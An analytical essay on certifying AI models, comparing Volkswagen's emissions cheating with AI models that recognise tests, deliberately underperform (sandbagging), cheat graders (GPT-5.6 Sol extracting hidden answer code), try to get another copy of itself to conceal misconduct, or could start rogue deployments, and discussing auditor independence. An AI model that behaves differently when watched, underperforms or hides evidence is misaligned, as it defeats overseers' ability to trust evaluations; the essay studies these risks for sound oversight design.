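Software in Volkswagen's cars could recognise the official emissions test by monitoring the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them in normal driving. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says about 590,000 such cars were sold in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen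 Violations*). Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving three diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. Both were Volkswagens, according to the university's news service (WVU Today, 2015).

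Official checks missed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software for years. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that carmakers had to test some cars after production, and that the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. European regulators, who relied more on government testing before sale, missed the software too. The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but only a different kind of test exposed the software.

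An AI model can pass a test and behave differently in use for three reasons. The developer may submit a special version for testing. Training may unintentionally teach the model to behave well in settings that resemble tests. Or the model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. It may learn to do this without any instruction from its developer, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests.

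### A special version for the test

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a model whose tested version differed from the one people could download. When Meta released the model in April 2025, an "experimental" version had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. LMArena, which runs the ranking, said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). In LMArena's published comparisons, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). LMArena said it would also test the standard, downloadable version.

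heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta's name for the model included the word "Experimental". But Meta's launch statement, which Willison also quotes, used the experimental version's score to promote Maverick. This is worse for a customer than choosing the best of several private versions, because the high-scoring version was not the one Meta offered.

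A certifier can record a hash of the weights it tested to prevent the developer from substituting a different model later. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can check them against the hash. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders need other methods to check that it is the one tested.

### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by showing a model records of AI conversations and asking which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. Its main measure is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher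 than that company's older ones.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), used 1,000 records. Its best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which models act as agents, for instance by using software tools. The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes models answer the question honestly, which nobody has verified. The wording of the question also matters, and one fixed set of questions understated some models' scores by up to 0.08.

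A certificate can be misleading even if the model sometimes fails to tell tests from real use. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It complies with 1% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 20% when it does not. It would then comply with about 5% of harmful requests in testing and about 16% in real use, more than three times the rate.

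### How training contributes

Training can increase evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found in 2025 that this awareness rose during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Li and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. One plausible reason is that models earn these rewards on artificial tasks with automatic scoring, where noticing how the scoring works helps them score higher.

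*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) follows the process in more detail, using copies of the Olmo models that their developer publishes from several stages of training. The models' internal activity already differed between test prompts and ordinary ones before the models had learned to follow instructions. The difference became clearer when the models trained on examples of good answers, and changed little afterwards.

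A model could also behave differently in tests without recognising that it is being tested. If a developer trains it to refuse thousands of neatly worded harmful requests, it may learn to refuse that style of request but comply with a messier one from a real user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to add optional labels to its computer code in tests but not in real use.

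### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The evidence is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning and found that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the models acted covertly. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on several open models in which edits to the reasoning had small effects at most.

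Recognising a test probably affects a model's abilities less than its behaviour. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), exam-like wording made one open model write longer reasoning about maths problems without consistently improving its accuracy. A model can be more polite or cautious in a test, but it can't make itself better at maths. It can still deliberately underperform, which is what matters in tests of dangerous abilities.

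Examiners often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. When Heidari and colleagues studied six open models, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, yet tests could be told apart from ordinary use better than chance using any of the models' internal activity. How test-like a prompt appeared in that activity barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

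Training a model not to mention tests could make it harder to tell when the model recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that learned not to discuss tests in its reasoning but could still recognise them almost as well as before. A certifier should ask the developer whether it trained the model this way, because the model's silence would then be poor evidence that it hadn't recognised the test.

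An examiner may have to withhold a verdict when a model mentions being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model said it was in a test often enough to make the results unreliable. A certifier needs the same option, and a rule that an inconclusive result does not count as a pass.

### Can examiners detect sandbagging?

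The UK AI Security Institute ran an exercise with FAR.AI and Anthropic to test whether examiners could find models that underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. It kept a secret way to unlock their full ability, to prove that they were holding back. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second team did badly.

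In the first round, the testers had 160 hours of staff time to read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they considered fit for release was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

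However, further training restored the hidden abilities very effectively. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test brought both sandbaggers back to full performance, although the team ran out of time and tried this on one of them only after the exercise was over. Further training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

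That ambiguity matters less to a certifier than to someone trying to establish whether the model hid its ability. The certifier only has to decide whether the model exceeds a limit on dangerous ability, and can use the score after training, whatever caused the improvement. This could make a model that was not underperforming on purpose look more dangerous than it is under normal conditions, but anyone who obtained the weights could train it in the same way.

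The method requires the right examples, since training on examples from other tests did not work. The examiners in the exercise used answers from a more capable model. If the model being tested is a new frontier model, there may be no more capable one, so human experts would have to write the answers. That may be impossible for tasks that no expert can do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models that learned to sandbag on their own might resist this training more than models that researchers trained to sandbag. The exercise used too few models to give an error rate.

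### Cheating during the test

A model can also get a misleading score by looking up the answers or exploiting the program that marks its work. Angulo and colleagues separate the two because they need different remedies. The answers may be in the test's own files, on the web, or on a computer that the model should not be able to reach. Isolating the test helps stop the model from finding them, but if the model exploits the marking program, examiners have to fix the program. Examiners must check every run, because one model may cheat often on a test that another completes without cheating.

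In June 2026, METR could not get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's time horizon.

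| Treatment of attempts in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed if cheating counted as failure, but not if cheating counted as success or if the attempts that involved cheating were left out. The first method assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which makes a dangerous model look safer. The second assumes that a similar shortcut would exist in real use. The third removed the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

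METR considered none of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A certifier that needs a firmer answer could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. It should also report the cheating separately, since a model that breaks the rules to finish a test may do the same when working for a customer. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the certifier would need to publish that wording once it retired the tasks.

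The record of a test may be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues report that an independent investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that the transcripts of the agents' actions had been altered. Monitoring from outside the test environment would give examiners a second record.

A model with a clean record is not necessarily safer than one that cheats openly. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because more serious problems would probably have shown up too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

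### What examiners can do

Making tests more realistic gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. This can correct errors in both directions, since a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test, or worse if it thinks a simulation has no consequences. One method is to take real conversations, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. But Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, the style of the model that wrote the earlier ones still affected how test-like the conversation seemed. They want examiners to publish, alongside the results, a score for how recognisable each test is as a test.

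Examiners also need a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. By comparing the two, examiners can see how much of a model's good behaviour depends on safeguards that the developer could later remove.

A model's internal activity might show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in that activity associated with tests. They can also strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Heidari and colleagues used this method to make models mention tests more often, but strong changes sometimes produced empty answers. In the sandbagging exercise, probes worked on one of the two sandbaggers but also raised false alarms about harmless quirks. For now, a probe's result can give examiners a reason to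 investigate further, but it is too unreliable to be the only reason for failing a model.

Checking the model after release is the nearest equivalent to the West Virginia road tests. Examiners would use ordinary customer accounts, send realistic requests and compare the replies with those from the original test. If the model refused 98% of harmful requests under test, about 400 requests in each setting would usually be enough to detect a fall to 94%. Incident reports could reveal failures too rare to show up in a sample of this size. These checks come too late to prevent the first harm, but they would make a developer less likely to benefit from submitting a special version for testing.

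### What the certificate covers after an update

Developers often change a model after they release it. If every small change required a full test, examiners would be overwhelmed and developers would have a reason to delay safety fixes. When METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it drew on its earlier conclusion that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI research or to operate and copy themselves outside human control. METR judged the new model to be such an improvement, with no critical changes to its design, training incentives or what it could use. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes.

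This approach is reasonable for one update, but small changes add up. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times as long by METR's usual method, though METR had revised its tasks in between and doubted the newer figure. If each of five updates makes a model 10% more capable than the one before, the fifth is 61% more capable than the original. Examiners should therefore compare each update with the last version that was fully tested, not the last version they approved.

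Changing a model's tools can affect its performance as much as changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness. A certificate should list the tools and computing budget it covers, and the developer should have to report any change to them. The table lists ways a certifier could respond to such changes.

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
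| Further training, or different weights | A short comparison with the last fully tested version, then a full test if the results differ |
| New tools, longer memory or a larger computing budget | Repeat the tests of dangerous abilities with the new set-up |
| Looser filters, or access for a new group of users | Repeat the tests of the safeguards |
| An urgent fix that only tightens a filter | Allow it at once and check it afterwards |
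| Publication of the weights | Require a separate certificate, because users can remove the safeguards |

### Checking which model a service runs

A company could also replace the model behind a service without telling anyone. It may do so for an innocent reason, such as saving money by running a compressed copy, but the certificate would no longer describe the model customers use.

Outsiders can look for a change in the model's answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, but the frequency of each answer should stay roughly the same if it hasn't. Suppose the certified model answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a colour, and the public service does so 50% of the time. With 400 answers from each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In practice, the examiner would use many prompts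 and keep them secret.

This method shows that something changed but not what. A new filter or hidden instruction can alter the answers even if the weights are the same. Some services send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a more capable model, so the examiner has to test both kinds. To make a fair comparison, the examiner also needs access to the certified version for as long as the certificate is valid.

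Secure hardware could provide more direct evidence. A protected chip on the server would calculate a hash of the weights as they load and sign it. The examiner would then compare it with the hash on the certificate. The signature would cover only that server and only what the chip measured, so the developer would also have to have the chip measure the filters and instructions, and show that customers' requests went to servers with such chips. Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Signed hashes and anonymous checks together would be more convincing than either alone.

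### When a certificate should expire

A certificate needs an expiry date even if the developer changes nothing, because people find better ways to use the same weights. They write better tools, discover new jailbreaks and can afford more computing power. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore becomes less reliable over time.

The certifier could set the certificate's expiry date by how close the model's score is to the limit. Suppose a model scores 8% on a test of dangerous ability, the limit is 20%, and better tools have been adding about 2 points a month to the scores of older models. At that rate, the model would reach the limit in six months, so a three-month certificate would leave some room for error. A model that scored 18% would reach the limit in a month, so it would need continuous monitoring or a stricter limit on access.

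The certifier can measure this rate by retesting old models with new tools. It should also be able to end a certificate early, for example after a serious incident or the discovery of a jailbreak that works on most requests. Expiry would stop new sales or trigger a retest, but people would still have any weights they had already downloaded. A certificate for published weights therefore has to allow for several years of improvement in tools, which makes it much harder to earn.

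### Use inside the company before release

All these dates start from a model's release, but a developer may use the model internally for months before then. During that time, the model may write code, run experiments or work on the next model, with access to systems that no customer can reach.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow within months.

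METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of model releases. A certificate covering only released models would have missed the risks METR was looking for.

Internal use can also show examiners how a model behaves in real work before the public has access, because the company can record what it does. OpenAI shared incidents from internal use with METR during the review of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A certifier could require such records before it tests a model for release, then compare them with the model's behavior in the test. The certifier would need a way to check that the company had not left out the worst incidents.

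## Can an examiner be independent of the developer it examines?

An examiner's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see, and who controls what it publishes. Often the developer both chooses and pays the examiner. An examiner who asks to see a developer's worst incidents also has to rely on the developer to hand them over. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it can study an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

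On 18 September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators inside AI companies be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories' minimum conditions were that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still see only what the developer chose to show it.

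### How certifier shopping works

Certifier shopping means choosing the least demanding certifier. In the earlier invented example, a developer went to a second certifier after the first had rejected its model. Shopping can also happen before any test, if the developer hires the examiner with the strongest reputation for leniency. Examiners then learn that such a reputation brings in work.

Suppose an examiner finds a serious fault in a model. Reporting it would cut the examiner's chance of winning $20 million of further work from that developer by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $10 million. If the examiner keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $100 million in fines and lost clients, an expected loss of only $2 million. An examiner that cared only about money would therefore keep quiet.

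In general, honesty pays if

*qL* > *dF*,

where *q* is the chance that somebody discovers a false report, *L* is what the examiner then loses, *d* is the fall in its chance of more work after an honest one, and *F* is the value of that work. Illinois and California forbid audit fees that depend on the result. That rule does not change *d* or *F*, because the reward for leniency comes with the next contract.

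If somebody other than the developer assigned the examiner, the examiner would no longer lose work over an unfavorable report, and *d* would fall to zero. If somebody repeated one test in five at random, *q* would rise to about 20% and the expected penalty to $20 million. Either reform would be enough in this example.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on these reforms comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

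The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system, where they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended partly on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so a lack of skill did not cause the false reports under the old one.

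Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

This is strong evidence that an examiner's incentives can ruin an audit and that better incentives can repair it. But the new system combined changes to how auditors were chosen, where their fees came from, how their work was rechecked and, eventually, what their pay was based on. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment or the repeat checks would have worked without the other.

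Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with the limit. If an AI examiner wrongly reports that a model is unlikely to escape human control, a second team may have no better way to discover the error. In that case, *q* would stay low even if somebody repeated every test. Some AI tests, such as attacks on a simulated network or checks that a developer's test logs match its published scores, are more like pollution measurements, and repeat checks should work best for these.

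### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. A bank could ask several agencies for a provisional opinion and hire the one with the most favourable. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

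A few large clients brought in much of the business of rating these bonds, as in the market for frontier AI audits. But the agencies also relied on statistical models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made many of the same mistakes. The case shows the danger of letting the seller choose and pay the examiner, but it doesn't show that an independent examiner with a poor test would do much better.

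In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. A plan for assigning AI examiners could also be studied and never adopted.

An examiner can also depend on the developer's employees, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. A House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of these employees perceived potential undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software that later played a part in both crashes. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know the full range of conditions in which the software could act.

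So a regulator can have full legal powers and still approve a dangerous product because it lacks information. Examiners working inside AI companies remain employees of other organisations, so the case does not prove that they will fail. The FAA had also relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation does not always fail. But an AI regulator would start with fewer specialists of its own than the FAA had, and with no comparable safety record.

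### What an examiner can learn from different kinds of access

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues describe the main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, examiners send prompts to a model and read its answers. With white-box access, they can also see its weights and internal calculations and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the company's code, documents, training data and internal test results.

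Examiners with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the safeguards, instead of guessing. They can also look for knowledge that the model does not reveal in its answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging exercise, further training brought out abilities that the testers had missed, but such training requires more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Examiners can also learn things from documents and staff that no test of the model would show, such as that managers ignored an earlier warning.

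Developers worry that wider access will leak their secrets, and the risk is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's machines and letting examiners run their own analysis on them through a controlled connection. This protects the weights, but the developer still needs contracts and physical security to protect what examiners learn from documents and conversations.

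Examiners working inside the companies have found faults that customers could not have found. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, with a similar result.

Examiners also need enough time to use their access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before release was more than three weeks, and another said more than two. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave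 a large part of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also shows what competing companies were willing to let one examiner see and publish. METR used the companies' internal models and had access to the models' unedited written reasoning and to confidential information about how fast each company was progressing.

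METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and no company had a right to approve it. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication, then made minor corrections and additions.

However, the companies could still remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved its confidential information for publication.

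Letting companies withdraw silently from a review can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose five companies join, and the one with the worst problems withdraws after reading its private report. The public then sees results from four fairly careful companies and never learns about the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but readers had no way to check. METR could have solved this by announcing the participants at the start.

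METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which removes one source of pressure. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Companies had given it free computing credits in earlier years, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reports.

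Access is a more important source of pressure than those credits. METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the review and how hard METR resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In the formula for certifier shopping, *F* is the value of future work. For METR, that value is access to the next model instead of a fee, and a developer can withhold access just as easily.

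METR also seems able to criticise a company without losing access. Five months after METR publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic gave it wider access than before. One case does not show that access is secure, especially since METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. A review that could delay a profitable release would be a harder test of whether METR keeps its access.

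### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The evaluators would examine training as it happens, report incidents and check whether the company follows its safety commitments.

Amodei cites the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes station supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors act for a government, while Anthropic's evaluators are there by invitation. Even government supervisors can become too close to the people they watch. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review from David Beim, a finance professor. He found in 2009 that its supervisors were often too deferential to the banks.

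Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) confirms press reports that the company engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

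Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture sells a security product based on Claude and expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. The researchers' letter, published the same day as the partnership, would rule out an evaluator with so much other business with the company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers too.

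Publication terms were harder to settle than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

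Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see this team's work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has narrower access. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage, with more limited rights.

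OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed available for OpenAI.

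| Arrangement | What the examiner may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More than the lowest tier, less than METR | Much the same rights as METR |
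| Anthropic's lowest tier, including SecureBio | What it needs for one narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, but no document records it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said. This protects OpenAI from false accusations, but it also gives the company control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

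METR's terms at Anthropic are therefore stronger than Apollo's at OpenAI in two respects. METR has broader access, and no published condition gives Anthropic a similar power over conversations. But both companies chose their own examiners, can redact material, and let the examiner object in public. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for competitors.

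OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", not everything an employee could see. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the outside teams, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's source for the narrower scope is OpenAI's own announcement. The blogger thezvi praises the choice of all four organisations but still concludes that the terms do not meet the pledge. OpenAI connects the programme to the White House accord, which calls only for an outside assessment of safety controls.

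Both programmes improve on testing through an ordinary customer account, but they are voluntary, so an examiner has to consider whether it will be invited back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a federal law. A legal right to stay would protect an evaluator's independence more than another promise about editing.

### Remedies for choice and pay

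With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and a third party would pay the examiners from it. This would fix the problem with Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture, provided the contributions were compulsory. In a voluntary pool with about five large contributors, as in Hassabis's industry-funded body, any of them could threaten to leave. Pooling also helps little if each developer still chooses its examiner, because lenient examiners will keep getting more work.

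Random assignment deals with that problem directly, but few organisations can examine a frontier model, and they have different skills. SecureBio could not replace a team that studies models' internal activity. The draw would have to be within each speciality, and it would exclude anyone with a commercial interest, such as Accenture in its current position. A developer should be able to object to an examiner for a stated reason, such as close ties to a competitor. If it did not have to give a reason, it could keep rejecting examiners until it got a lenient one.

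An examiner assigned at random would also know little about the company at first. A fixed term of perhaps three years would give it time to learn, and would keep *d* at zero if the developer had no say in the examiner's next assignment. The companies and evaluators have discussed banning embedded staff from working at two developers at once. That would protect secrets, but it could make an evaluator dependent on a single developer. Separate teams, as METR has, seem better, though a small organisation may lack the staff for them.

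Licensing excludes unqualified examiners. It also raises *L* in the formula, since an examiner that hides a fault could lose its licence and, with it, its whole business. But a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed examiner. The threat of losing a licence is also weak when there are so few examiners that the government needs all of them.

A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if OpenAI isn't paying them now. Cooling-off periods address this by making examiners wait before they can work for a company they have examined. California proposed a 12-month ban on auditors joining the companies they had audited, but dropped it. A ban would make auditing less attractive, since the companies being audited are also the main employers in the field. The fairest version would probably apply only to senior examiners and continue part of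 their salary during the ban.

### The clearinghouse proposal

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh combine several of these remedies in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry, assign auditors to audits and oversee the auditing firms directly.

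This is the only American proposal discussed here under which the developer would neither choose nor pay the examiner. Its main weakness is that membership would be voluntary, so a company could stay out if it expected a bad audit, or leave after getting one. Insurers and government buyers could reduce that problem by refusing to deal with companies outside the scheme, but a law requiring frontier developers to belong would be more reliable.

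Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so they want private auditors to do the technical work under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would be exposed to the same political pressure, and an administration that controlled it could steer hostile auditors towards a company it disliked. A public lottery would partly protect against this, because officials would publish the list of eligible auditors before each draw and anyone could see whether they had interfered.

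The clearinghouse would also need a rule on access. An auditor chosen by lottery and paid from a pool learns little if the developer shows it only selected documents. Congress could require developers to give an assigned auditor the same access their own risk teams have, using METR's terms at Anthropic as a starting point.

### Government examiners

A government examiner does not need a developer's fees, but it may still need the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement under which the company gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time and let the attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI needed OpenAI's permission to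 do this valuable work.

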